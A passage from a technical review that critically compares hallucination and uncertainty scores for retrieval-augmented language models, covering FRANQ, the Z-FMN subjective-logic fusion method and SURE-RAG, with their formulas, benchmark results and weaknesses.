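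The mismatch in scales probably explains much of this. When all samples agree, semantic entropy is 0 and the sum of eigenvalues is 1. With the signs reversed so that higher means more confident, such an answer gets 0 if it has full support and −1 if it has none. Unless the two measures are rescaled to match, every change in AlignScore then changes the composite, and AlignScore only weakly indicates whether answers to these questions are true.

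Another of the researchers' tests fits this explanation. When they replaced AlignScore's graded value with a yes-or-no verdict at 0.5, the uncalibrated score on Llama 3B rose from 0.403 to 0.524. With separate fits, the same change lowered the score from 0.541 to 0.515. The researchers write that such thresholds consistently made results worse, but that holds only for the calibrated versions.

The full method beats the best of its parts on all four models, but only by 0.016 to 0.022. On Llama 3B, FRANQ and semantic entropy each have a stated margin of 0.008, so their ranges just touch. Still, the gains are similar across the four models, which is better evidence than any one comparison. The researchers picked the two confidence measures for their performance on Llama 3B with these question sets, so the results on the other three models are the fairer test.

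The results vary by question set, which the averages don't show. On Llama 3B, FRANQ outperforms all its components on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, but semantic entropy does better on PopQA (0.496 against 0.477) and the sum of eigenvalues does slightly better on Natural Questions (0.411 against 0.409). On Falcon 3B, the sum of eigenvalues is clearly ahead on PopQA and SimpleQA.

FRANQ's average therefore benefits from never doing very badly. Using the best of its three signals for each question set would average 0.539 on Llama 3B, almost the same as FRANQ, and 0.486 on Falcon 3B, slightly better than FRANQ. This comparison favours the single signals because it chooses them after seeing the test results. But anyone with the 200 labelled questions that FRANQ uses could also use them to choose a single signal, so FRANQ should have to outperform a signal chosen that way.

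XGBoost does much worse than FRANQ when both use the same three signals, and on Llama 3B it also does worse than semantic entropy alone. It has to learn from the training questions how the signals interact, whereas FRANQ's formula already specifies this. With so few examples, XGBoost probably overfits. However, it beats FRANQ on Gemma 12B when given all the available signals. A logistic regression with a product term would have been a stronger baseline because it has far fewer parameters to fit.

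The appendix also reports expected calibration error, which for Llama 3B's short answers averages 0.07 for both calibrated versions and 0.64 without calibration. XGBoost has an error of 0.15 to 0.17. Lexical similarity, which measures word overlap among the sampled answers, also reaches 0.07 and needs no labels.

### Long answers

The long answers give the best reason to treat supported and unsupported claims separately. Across all of Llama 3B's claims, probability without the passages predicts truth with an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing. Among unsupported claims alone, its AUROC is 0.667, the highest of any signal tested.

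This signal fails on the full set because it also varies with whether a claim is supported. The model would often have been unlikely to write a supported claim without the passage it came from, so supported claims tend to get low values, even though most are true. Signals that perform at about chance level on the unsupported claims have a precision-recall area of about 0.09, which suggests that about 9% of unsupported claims are false. If so, unsupported claims account for nearly all the false claims in the dataset. That would also explain why the measure for supported claims hardly matters here, since almost none of those claims are false.

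The composite's results are less regular than on short answers. These are the rejection ratios:

| Model | No calibration | Single fits | Separate fits | Best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.181 | 0.256 | 0.223 | 0.207 (P(True)) |
| Falcon 3B | 0.362 | 0.090 | 0.354 | 0.287 (MaxNLI) |
| Llama 8B | 0.162 | −0.047 | 0.184 | 0.138 (token entropy) |
| Gemma 4B | 0.200 | 0.401 | 0.208 | 0.216 (claim-conditioned probability) |

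Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Claim-conditioned probability counts only the uncertainty that would change a claim's meaning.

Separate fits beat the best single signal on three of the four models and come close on Gemma 4B. Single fits are erratic, scoring highest on two models but worse than chance on a third. Fadeeva and colleagues state that some version of FRANQ came first in every long-answer setting, but token entropy had a higher precision-recall area on Llama 8B (0.102 against 0.081). Picking the best of three versions after the test would also overstate how well FRANQ would work for a user. If separate fits are chosen in advance, FRANQ looks useful but not dependable. The test had so few false claims that the ranking of the methods could easily change in a larger one.

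On all four models, XGBoost scores below the version of FRANQ with separate fits, whether it uses only FRANQ's signals or all the available signals. Although XGBoost has no built-in idea of faithfulness, the first tree it learned for Llama 3B resembles FRANQ. The tree splits claims by AlignScore, then uses the claim's ordinary probability if support is high and its probability without the passages if support is low.

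On Llama 3B's long answers, the calibration error is 0.44 without calibration, 0.02 with single fits and 0.03 with separate fits. A constant score of about 0.94, the share of true claims among those with a definite label, would give an equally low error, so these low values are weak evidence for FRANQ in particular.

### Irrelevant and falsified passages

Fadeeva and colleagues also damaged the retrieved passages in the short-answer tests with Llama 3B. In one test they replaced half of the passages with unrelated ones, which lowered accuracy by 7% on average. The other test used the passages that GPT-4o had rewritten to include plausible errors. These are the rejection ratios:

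| Score | Half unrelated | Half falsified |
|---|---|---|
| FRANQ, separate fits | 0.553 | 0.478 |
| FRANQ, single fits | 0.549 | 0.475 |
| FRANQ, no calibration | 0.393 | 0.331 |
| XGBoost, FRANQ's three signals | 0.402 | 0.471 |
| Degree matrix | 0.548 | 0.406 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.537 | 0.447 |
| Probability without the passages | 0.220 | 0.412 |
| AlignScore | 0.234 | −0.028 |

Unrelated passages only slightly reduced the performance of the better scores. The degree matrix, which uses the average similarity between sampled answers, comes within 0.005 of FRANQ without AlignScore or labels.

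Falsified passages made AlignScore perform slightly worse than chance, as expected when many supported answers are wrong. Semantic entropy performed better than the results of Zhou and colleagues would suggest. Their models read a single misleading passage. Here, about half of the passages kept their original text, and the conflict between true and false versions may have made the sampled answers vary.

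FRANQ's result on falsified passages comes from a modified version of the method. For supported answers, this version replaces semantic entropy with the probability the model assigns to the answer without the passages, because that measure worked best under these conditions. The change is sound because a low probability without the passages is evidence against the source, which neither support nor ordinary confidence can provide.

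But the operators of a working system would not know in advance that its sources were false, so they would not know to make this change. If the training questions also came with falsified passages, the fits would also have reflected how often supported answers were wrong under those conditions. The result therefore shows that FRANQ can be adapted to a known kind of corruption, not that the standard version withstands it. XGBoost did almost as well with the same signals.

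The replacement measure also cannot flag a false claim unless the model has already learned the relevant facts. The model may assign equally low probabilities to true and false statements about a recent event or an obscure person.

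## Weighting each signal by how much evidence it carries

FRANQ measures source support with a single number, so a claim that the passages contradict and a claim that they never mention can both get a low value. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the rules for a free trial, which require new users to verify their identity before the trial starts. An answer that no verification is needed contradicts the rules. The rules don't mention priority email support, so they neither support nor contradict an answer that the trial includes it, and the company may well offer it.

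A source that contradicts a claim is evidence that the claim is wrong. If the sources don't address the claim, there is little or no grounding evidence either way, so the score should rely on its other signals. A plain average cannot do this because it needs a number for every signal. If the missing evidence is scored as 0.5, it pulls the score of an otherwise well-supported claim towards the middle, just as strongly as real evidence of a 50% chance would.

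*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) proposes a detector, Z-FMN, that records both which way each signal points and how much evidence it carries. Z-FMN needs no labelled examples.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Z-FMN represents each signal as an opinion in subjective logic, an extension of probability theory. An opinion about a claim divides a total of 1 between belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ units of evidence for the claim and $s$ units against it,

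$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

$W$ is the weight of the starting assumption, and Kaman sets it to 2. To turn an opinion into a probability, one splits the uncertainty according to a base rate $a$, the chance that the claim is supported before any evidence comes in. Kaman sets $a$ to one half, so

$$P = b + au = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and $P$ is 0.5. One unit in favour raises $P$ to 0.67, and ten units raise it to 0.92.

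The weight of 2 comes from Audun Jøsang's work on subjective logic. For a yes-or-no question, it means that every probability is equally plausible at the start. Jøsang explains in *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion* why the weight should not grow with the number of possible outcomes. With 100 outcomes and a weight of 100, an event observed 100 times in a row would have a probability of only about one half.

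An ordinary probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a question that appeared three times in a model's training data, with three different answers, and one that appeared 3,000 times, with the same three answers. If the answers are equally common, each has a probability of one third in both cases. In subjective logic, the uncertainty would be 0.4 in the first case and below 0.001 in the second.

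### Fusion adds the evidence counts

Z-FMN combines two opinions with a rule called cumulative fusion:

$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{u_1+u_2-u_1u_2}$$

Disbelief is 1 minus the sum of belief and uncertainty. Combining two opinions multiplies each one's belief by the other's uncertainty, so an opinion with little evidence has little influence.

The rule looks complicated, but it only adds up the evidence. Let $n_1 = r_1+s_1+W$ and $n_2 = r_2+s_2+W$, so that $b_1 = r_1/n_1$, $u_1 = W/n_1$, and likewise for the second opinion. The top and bottom of the fraction for belief become

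$$b_1u_2+b_2u_1 = \frac{W(r_1+r_2)}{n_1n_2}, \qquad u_1+u_2-u_1u_2 = \frac{W(n_1+n_2-W)}{n_1n_2}$$

Dividing one by the other leaves

$$b = \frac{r_1+r_2}{r_1+r_2+s_1+s_2+W}$$

The fused belief is the one you would get by pooling all the evidence and counting the starting assumption once. In Jøsang's example, two sensors monitor a production line at different times, and each records 198 good parts and no faulty ones, giving an uncertainty of 0.01. Fusing the two results gives an uncertainty of 0.005, the same as for one sensor that recorded 396 good parts.

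### Where the evidence comes from

Z-FMN first turns an answer into a network whose nodes are concepts (content words in their dictionary form). It links two concepts if they are within three grammatical steps of each other in a sentence. In one news summary about a submarine, Llama 2 7B invented a fire that injured someone. The links around "fire", "extinguish" and "injury" had high risk scores, while those around "shipyard" and "repair" had low ones.

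Each concept and link then gets three opinions. The model opinion uses eleven texts, the answer and ten resamples, and each text contributes one unit of evidence about a link. If the text contains the link, the probability of the least likely word on the path between the two concepts counts for the link, and the rest of the unit counts against it. If the text doesn't contain the link, the full unit counts against it.

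For the source opinion, an NLI model compares the link's sentence with chunks of the retrieved text and estimates the probabilities of entailment, $e$, and contradiction, $c$. These become $10e$ units of evidence for and $10c$ against. The neutral probability adds nothing to either side.

The third opinion comes from a detector introduced in *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023). It uses an NLI model to estimate how far each resample contradicts the sentence, and averages the results into a score $\sigma$. Z-FMN counts $\sigma$ as $10(1-\sigma)$ units of evidence for the sentence and $10\sigma$ units against it.

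Suppose a link appears in ten of the eleven texts with an average confidence of 0.9. The model opinion then has 9 units for and 2 against, which gives a probability of 10/13, or 0.77. This table adds the source opinion and leaves out the third one for now:

| Source verdict | Evidence for | Evidence against | Source alone | Fused with model | Plain average with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
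| Contradiction | 0.5 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

In this example, fusion and averaging differ almost entirely in how they treat a source that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Such a source barely changes the fused score but lowers the average by 0.13. When the source contradicts the claim, the two methods give nearly the same score.

A score that treats contradicted claims separately can still penalize them less than unsupported ones. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) scores diagnostic reports by the weighted share of their claims that have support, and multiplies the weight of contradicted claims by a penalty between 0 and 1. With equal weights, three supported claims and one unsupported claim score 0.75. If the fourth claim is contradicted instead and the penalty is 0.5, the score rises to 3/3.5, or about 0.86. Any penalty below 1 has this effect.

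### Only the source's weight varies

Adding up all three opinions, with $r_M$ for the model opinion's evidence in favour, gives the whole score in one line:

$$P = \frac{r_M + 10e + 10(1-\sigma) + 1}{23 + 10(e+c)}$$

The risk of a link is $1-P$. The name Z-FMN refers to Z-numbers, which pair a value with its reliability, but the score does not use the value.

The model opinion always has 11 units of evidence and the SelfCheckGPT opinion always has 10. The source opinion's total varies between 0 and 10. The source can therefore supply at most 10 of 31 units, although Kaman writes that a confident source dominates the result. If the source fully contradicts a link that the model writes with complete confidence and repeats in every resample, $P$ is 22/33, or 0.67, so the system would rate this confident error as more likely supported than not.

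The formula also treats missing evidence in three different ways. A neutral source adds no evidence. A resample that omits a link counts fully against it in the model opinion, even if it expresses the same fact in other words. SelfCheckGPT divides the contradiction probability by the sum of the contradiction and entailment probabilities, so a resample that is almost certainly neutral still counts as a full observation. FRANQ's MaxNLI divides the entailment probability by the same sum.

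Kaman tested a model opinion closer to the original principle. This opinion counts an omission against a link only if the resample mentions the surrounding concepts or the two concepts that the link joins. In this test, it ranked links less well than counting every omission did, lowering AUROC by 0.052, even though many omissions are probably just differences in wording.

Ignoring a neutral source also makes more sense for detecting false claims than unfaithful ones, but Kaman tested Z-FMN on faithfulness labels.

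### The test on RAGTruth

For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected about 18,000 answers and had people mark every span that conflicts with the supplied text or has no basis in it. They labelled unsupported details as hallucinations even when those details might be true. Unsupported content was much more common than conflicting content. Two annotators marked each answer, and they agreed on 78.8% of spans.

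Kaman used 1,350 of the test answers, 450 each from Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all models from 2023. The answers were split evenly between responses to questions, news summaries, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. A link counted as hallucinated if either of its words fell in a marked span. By this rule, 7.4% of the 201,782 links were hallucinated.

These are the AUROCs, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task. Some are calculated from the reported differences.

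| Method | Links | Concepts | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-FMN | 0.793 | 0.762 | 0.672 |
| Plain mean of the three risks | 0.787 | 0.772 | not reported |
| Source entailment | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.665 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.725 | 0.729 | 0.623 |
| Maximum of the three risks | 0.685 | 0.704 | not reported |
| Model opinion alone | 0.664 | 0.642 | not reported |
| Token probability | 0.610 | 0.600 | 0.481 |
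| Trained stacking | 0.802 | 0.786 | not reported |

Stacking is a logistic regression on six features from the same signals, trained on the RAGTruth labels. It beats Z-FMN by 0.009 on links and 0.024 on concepts.

On links, Z-FMN reliably beats its best single signal, source entailment, by 0.026. On concepts and whole answers, the differences of 0.009 and 0.007 are within the margin of error. Z-FMN scores a whole answer by its riskiest link, and the average answer has about 150 links, so one badly scored link can determine the whole score.

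Almost all of Z-FMN's gain over source entailment comes from the descriptions written from structured data, where it leads by 0.074 to 0.096 for each model. It trails by 0.015 to 0.030 on question answering and by 0.010 on Llama 2 13B's summaries. Its average lead over all nine combinations of model and task is 0.026, so the average for the six question and summary combinations must be slightly below zero.

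Kaman explains that the NLI model was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences and is weaker on structured data. When entailment works poorly, the other signals can help. But a better entailment model could remove much of this advantage, and the comparison includes neither AlignScore nor a language model judge. For question answering from retrieved passages, the main use of the composites in earlier sections, the comparison gives no reason to prefer Z-FMN to entailment alone.

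How each method treats details the source doesn't mention may explain part of the loss on questions. The source entailment baseline scores risk as $1-e$, so a neutral verdict counts as high risk, which suits labels that count every unmentioned detail as an error. Z-FMN ignores the neutral verdict and relies on the model and its resamples, which may agree on an invented detail. Source entailment also ranked subtle inventions better than any other method, with an AUROC of 0.806. Z-FMN beat SelfCheckGPT on these by 0.18, since resamples seldom contradict a detail the model invents every time.

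### Telling contradictions from inventions

An opinion can tell a reviewer what is wrong with a link as well as how risky it is. Kaman suggests that high disbelief points to a contradiction, which one can check against the source, and high uncertainty to an invention, which needs an outside check. These are the average source opinions for each kind of link, with disbelief calculated as the remainder:

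| Kind of link | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicted | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

Among hallucinated links, uncertainty partly separates contradictions from inventions, with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.602 for the risk score. But disbelief does not work as suggested, because it is slightly higher on average for invented links than for contradicted ones. The NLI model rarely gives a high contradiction score even when annotators found a contradiction, so cases like the second row of the worked example are probably uncommon.

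Fusion does not add to this ability. The fused uncertainty, $2/(23+10(e+c))$, depends only on the NLI model's neutral probability, so ranking links by that probability gives the same AUROC, as Kaman acknowledges. The opinion has the advantage of keeping this information alongside the risk score.

### How much the evidence weights contribute

Each of the three opinions improves the ranking of links. Removing the source opinion lowers AUROC by 0.044, removing the model opinion by 0.040, and removing the SelfCheckGPT opinion by 0.017. For concepts, the model opinion adds little. Most of the benefit therefore comes from combining different signals, and the method matters less, as long as it is not taking the maximum.

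Evidence-weighted fusion performs slightly better than the plain mean with links as the unit of text (by 0.005) and slightly worse with concepts (by 0.010). Both differences are statistically reliable.

Kaman presents another test as the clearest evidence for the weights. The test keeps each signal's probability but gives each signal a constant uncertainty, which lowers AUROC by 0.015 on links and 0.012 on concepts. However, this change reduces fusion to an average with fixed weights. On links, that average scores 0.778, below the equal-weight mean's 0.787, so the test compares Z-FMN with a poorly weighted average. Z-FMN's lead of 0.005 over the equal-weight mean is a better estimate of what the varying weights add on links.

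Fusion still requires a choice of weights, although Kaman presents it as avoiding one, because someone has to decide that the source verdict counts as ten observations rather than two or fifty. Kaman fixed these numbers before the test, then tried 36 combinations, giving the source and SelfCheckGPT opinions between 1 and 50 observations each. AUROC on links ranged from 0.746 to 0.798. The lowest score is worse than that of source entailment alone, and the range is about ten times the difference between fusion and the plain mean.

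Kaman proposes letting the model opinion's weight vary too, for example with how often a concept appears in the training data. The method of Ma and colleagues could also set this weight. It treats the largest logits at each token as amounts of evidence, so a model that knows several good answers can have low uncertainty even if none has a high probability. Neither version has results in Z-FMN yet.

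### Reviewing the riskiest links

A more practical measure is how many hallucinated links a reviewer would find by checking the riskiest ones first.

| Method | Found by checking 10% of links | Found by checking 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Z-FMN | 40.7% | 59.7% |
| Source entailment | 37.4% | 56.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| Token probability | 13.0% | 27.5% |

The lead over source entailment is about three percentage points at both levels, but given the margin of error, it could be close to zero. Among the riskiest 5% of links, 36.5% are hallucinated, about five times the overall rate.

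These figures are hard to convert into reviewing time. Ten per cent of the links is about 15 per answer. Links in the same sentence usually share the same source and SelfCheckGPT evidence, so only the model opinion distinguishes them. The riskiest links may therefore cluster in a few sentences, and a reviewer would probably read those sentences instead of checking each link. Kaman did not compare the methods by the number of sentences read.

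The ten resamples take up most of the computing time. On two free T4 GPUs, generating and scoring an answer with its resamples took 65 seconds for Llama 2 7B, 103 for Mistral 7B and 125 for Llama 2 13B. The entailment checks took about 9 seconds, and fusion took milliseconds. Source entailment comes within 0.026 of Z-FMN's AUROC on links, and it takes a small fraction of the time because it needs no resamples.

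The test's labels are also probably incomplete. Yu and colleagues report that new annotators found 865 hallucinated spans in 408 RAGTruth answers where the original labels had 86. Kaman used the original labels, so some of the links counted as false alarms were probably real errors. Better labels could change the differences of 0.005 or 0.010 between methods.

### Counting the same resamples twice

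Cumulative fusion assumes that the opinions come from independent evidence. In *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), Jøsang recommends adding the evidence from two observers if they watched a process at different times, and averaging it if they watched at the same time.

Z-FMN's model opinion and SelfCheckGPT opinion use the same ten resamples, so adding their evidence, as Z-FMN does, counts the resamples twice. Suppose that in the worked example the SelfCheckGPT opinion has 8 units for the claim and 2 against. Adding it brings the totals, including the contradicting source, to 17.5 for and 13 against. The score rises from 0.47 to 0.57, which puts a contradicted claim above one half. Averaging the two opinions before adding the source would give 9 for and 11 against, for a score of 0.45.

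The resamples aren't independent of each other either, because they come from the same model and can repeat the same mistake. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the simple case in which $k$ sources have normally distributed errors of equal size and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Together they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. At a correlation of 0.3, ten resamples would be worth 2.7. For self-consistent errors, where the correlation is close to 1, they would be worth little more than one.

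Correcting too much also loses information. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once, both followed the instruction almost perfectly. But when reports from the same source erred independently, the models' answers moved further from the exact probability. The SelfCheckGPT opinion also adds information to Z-FMN despite the overlap, particularly on contradictions, perhaps because it compares meanings while the model opinion matches words.

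Kaman acknowledges that the shared resamples probably make the fused uncertainty too small. Kamelhar decided against full belief fusion because the tool outputs in one investigation aren't independent sources either.

### Calibration and the assumed base rate

Z-FMN ranks links fairly well, but its risk scores are far above the observed error rates. Its expected calibration error on links is 0.349, compared with 0.172 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.011 for trained stacking. If the scores are too high across the whole range, they must average about 0.42, although only 7.4% of links are labelled as hallucinated.

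Kaman attributes this to the base rate of one half, which treats a link as equally likely to be supported or unsupported before any evidence. A realistic base rate for these data would be about 0.93. But the base rate counts for only 2 of the 23 to 33 units in the formula, so changing it to 0.93 would lower each risk score by less than 0.04. The base rate therefore explains only a small part of the error.

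The omissions are a more likely cause. If the model writes a link with complete confidence but words all ten resamples differently, the model opinion has 1 unit of evidence for the link and 10 against, which gives a probability of 0.15. Many correct links could get high risk scores this way. RAGTruth may also contain unmarked errors, in which case the true error rate is higher than 7.4% and the calibration is better than it appears.

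Kaman recommends either checking a fixed share of links or fitting the scores to observed error rates on a small labelled sample. The second option loses the advantage of needing no labels. If labels are available, stacking ranks better and is already well calibrated, though Kaman did not test how few labels it needs.

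## A score built from verdicts on each retrieved passage

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, May 2026) describes a score that uses only evidence signals, whereas Z-FMN limits how much the source can count. Its uncertainty comes from the retriever and a verifier that reads the passages, not from the model that wrote the answer. The main test uses reference answers and altered copies of them, none written by a model. SURE-RAG therefore shows how well evidence signals work without generation confidence.

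The system labels each answer as supported, refuted or insufficient, and gives the user only supported answers. These labels depend on the particular answer, unlike Joren and colleagues' binary label.

### Why the best passage and the average both mislead

Qiu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, as the verifier. It takes the question, the answer and one passage at a time. Like an NLI model, it outputs the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or is neutral.

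Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-step question, "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. As an invented example, suppose the system retrieves five passages for the answer "1969", and the verifier gives a support of 0.8 to each of the two needed passages and 0.05 to each of the other three.

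| Passages retrieved | Highest support | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed passages and three others | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| The birth-year passage and four others | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The highest value is the same in both rows, so a rule based on the best passage gives the same score whether or not anything connects Bong to the film. The average falls, but even with complete evidence it is only 0.35, and picking the verdict with the highest average would give neutral. Averaging also hides contradictions. If the answer is "1959" and the birth-year passage refutes it with a probability of 0.9, the average refutation probability is only about 0.2.

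SURE-RAG passes the verdicts to a logistic regression as four groups of features:

- Coverage records which of the answer's claims have support.
- Relation strength consists of the highest support, the highest refutation and the average neutral probability.
- Uncertainty covers the entropy of the verdicts, disagreement between passages, and conflict between support and refutation.
- Retrieval uncertainty comes from the retriever's scores.

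Every answer in the test is short and counts as one claim, so coverage cannot show that one of two steps is missing. The regression probably detects the gap by combining high support with the average neutral probability, which rises when fewer passages are relevant. In effect, it counts supporting passages. That works on HotpotQA, where questions usually need two articles, but it could not distinguish a complete answer from a single passage from a two-step answer with a step missing. No part of the system processes two passages together, so it also could not determine whether they refer to the same Bong.

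The training labels have a related weakness. Qiu and colleagues label every needed passage as supporting the correct answer and refuting an altered answer. The passage that names the director is therefore labeled as refuting 1959, although it doesn't mention a birth year. The verifier can learn to predict that label only from the question and answer or from facts it already knows, although it is supposed to learn to check the answer against the passage.

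Using verdicts in their ordinary sense causes the opposite error. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 3.5 9B read all the passages together and gave one overall verdict, plus a stance for each passage. The system accepted the verdict only if at least one passage had a matching stance. For two claims, a pair of passages established the claim only when taken together. The model marked each passage as partial support, so the system replaced a correct verdict with "not enough information".

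Passage verdicts can also be more reliable than the overall verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten recent open models the same evidence and found 27 replies, from eight of the models, in which the overall verdict contradicted every confident passage stance. In 19 of those replies, the passage stances implied the correct label.

### The selective score

From the features, the regression estimates the probability that the answer is supported, which SURE-RAG treats as the probability that it is safe to give. It then subtracts an uncertainty penalty:

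$$s = P(\text{safe}) - \beta u$$

Here $u$ combines the entropy, disagreement, conflict, missing coverage and retrieval uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The system answers if "supported" is the most likely label and $s$ reaches a threshold. Qiu and colleagues choose both $\beta$ and the threshold on separate development data.

In an invented example, $\beta$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.70. An answer with $P(\text{safe})$ of 0.90 and $u$ of 0.50 scores 0.65, so the system withholds it. Another answer, with $P(\text{safe})$ of 0.80 and $u$ of 0.10, scores 0.75, so the system shows it to the user, even though the regression gives it a lower probability of being supported.

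This penalty is hard to justify in theory, because the regression already uses most of the same signals to estimate $P(\text{safe})$. A well-fitted regression would leave nothing to subtract. The penalty might still help if the regression fits badly, but the published tests don't compare $s$ with $P(\text{safe})$ alone. Subtracting the penalty also means $s$ is no longer a probability.

### Results on the HotpotQA test

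Qiu and colleagues built 4,026 examples from 900 HotpotQA questions. Some have all the needed facts plus distractors. Others lack a needed fact, contain related text that doesn't settle the question, or contain only distractors. To make refuted examples, the researchers kept the evidence and changed the answer, for instance by swapping a name or date.

The main measure is macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the three labels.

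| Method | Macro-F1 | F1 for "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.9075 | 0.8662 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.8951 | 0.8465 |
| One DeBERTa model reading all passages together | 0.8888 | 0.8496 |
| SURE-RAG's pooling-only version | 0.8383 | 0.7788 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.7284 | not reported |
| Average over passages | 0.6516 | 0.5444 |
| Word overlap alone | 0.6101 | 0.6394 |
| Best passage | 0.5948 | 0.3203 |

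The two simple rules do badly, as the *Parasite* example suggests. Word overlap alone beats the best-passage rule, and it also beats the average on supported answers. Much of SURE-RAG's lead over the two rules comes from training a classifier on the answer labels, since even its pooling-only version reaches 0.8383.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was not trained on this benchmark and had to return a label without reasoning first. SURE-RAG learned the benchmark's labelling rules from thousands of examples, so the gap between them partly reflects that advantage. The DeBERTa model that reads all the passages together is the fairer comparison, and it matches uncalibrated SURE-RAG.

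Even this tie depends on the retrieval scores. In the main test, these came from how the benchmark was built rather than from a real search, so they could reveal which kind of evidence an example contained. Without them, macro-F1 falls to 0.8370. Replacing them with scores from BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, gives 0.8347. Both figures are about 0.05 below that of the model that reads all the passages together, which never had those scores. Both are still far above the figure for averaging, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that retrieval scores do not drive the result.

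They are also no better than the pooling-only version, so coverage, disagreement and conflict seem to add nothing without the artificial retrieval scores. Removing disagreement from the full system even raises macro-F1 to 0.9060. That makes sense for two-step questions, where helpful passages and distractors should get different verdicts, so disagreement between them is not a warning sign.

For selective answering, risk is the share of given answers that the evidence doesn't support. When each method answers the 30% of questions it scores highest, SURE-RAG has a risk of 0.1642, compared with 0.2588 for averaging and 0.3183 for the best passage. The fall from 0.2588 to 0.1642 is therefore an improvement over averaging, a weak scoring rule, rather than over answering without a filter. The comparison leaves out the model that reads all passages together, and it includes no result without the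 artificial retrieval scores.

At 70% coverage, all these methods have a risk of about 0.54. The narrowing is largely a result of the data, though Qiu and colleagues present it as a limit of their method. At 50% coverage, SURE-RAG's risk is 0.36, so its safe answers make up 0.5 × 0.64 = 32% of all examples. The share is still 32% at 70% coverage, apparently because SURE-RAG had already found nearly all the supported answers at 50%. Any method that answers more questions than that must add mostly unsafe answers.

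Calibration lowers the expected calibration error of the safe-or-unsafe probability, measured before the penalty, from 0.0304 to 0.0198. The researchers fitted the calibration on data from the same benchmark, so the low error may not carry over to other questions. Calibration leaves the risk at 30% coverage almost unchanged, at 0.1670.

### Checks for shortcuts

A classifier can do well on constructed examples by recognising how they were made. Qiu and colleagues first tried SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts, and removed or replaced evidence to create cases where it was insufficient. They then trained deliberately crude classifiers and divided each one's macro-F1 by SURE-RAG's, so a ratio above 1 means the crude classifier scored higher.

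| Information used | Ratio on SciFact |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.92 |
| Length alone | 1.21 |
| The evidence alone | 1.29 |
| Word overlap alone | 1.41 |

The researchers rightly treated SciFact only as a warning. On the HotpotQA examples, the highest ratio is 0.68, for word overlap. However, the ratio also falls if SURE-RAG benefits from a different shortcut. The ratio is 0.73 when SURE-RAG's score excludes the artificial retrieval scores.

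Another check keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the evidence. SURE-RAG gave a higher probability of support with complete evidence than with incomplete or irrelevant evidence every time. The probability fell by an average of 0.80 when only distractors remained, but by 0.42 when a needed fact was missing, so partial evidence is harder to recognise as insufficient than irrelevant evidence.

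A perfect record here could come partly from surface cues, which change along with the evidence. Chen and colleagues tested a simple cue on their matched HotpotQA pairs, the smallest share of the question's important words that any one passage contains. Using this cue alone identified the sufficient set in 94.1% of pairs, while GPT-6 Luna scored 76.4%. After they added the same 20 passages to both sets, the cue's accuracy fell to 51%, close to guessing. SURE-RAG's examples have five passages on average, too few to hide such a cue, although its hard cases deliberately include related text with high word overlap.

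### The reversal on HaluBench

Qiu and colleagues also tested SURE-RAG on HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 answers labelled as hallucinated or not. SURE-RAG's F1 for finding unsafe answers was 0.3343, compared with 0.4863 for the best simple pooling rule and 0.7389 for GPT-4o. The researchers interpret this as evidence that checking sufficiency and detecting "natural" hallucinations are distinct problems, and they also mention domain shift, longer answers and mismatched labels as possible causes.

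The two tasks are more alike than this reading implies. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HaluBench, defines a hallucinated answer as one the context doesn't support, which is almost exactly SURE-RAG's definition of unsafe. Two thirds of HaluBench's answers come from HaluEval, which took its questions from HotpotQA, the source of SURE-RAG's own test. Most of HaluBench's errors are also artificial. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval, and GPT-4o altered correct answers for four of the other five parts. SURE-RAG had an F1 of 0.95 on altered answers in its own benchmark, so it should have done well on HaluBench if that skill were general.

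SURE-RAG scored so low on HaluBench that it would probably have done better by flagging every answer. In one HaluBench split described in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), 48% of the answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.65. SURE-RAG caught at most about a quarter of the unsafe answers, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. The simple rules used the same verifier and did better, which suggests that the learned combination of features transferred especially badly.

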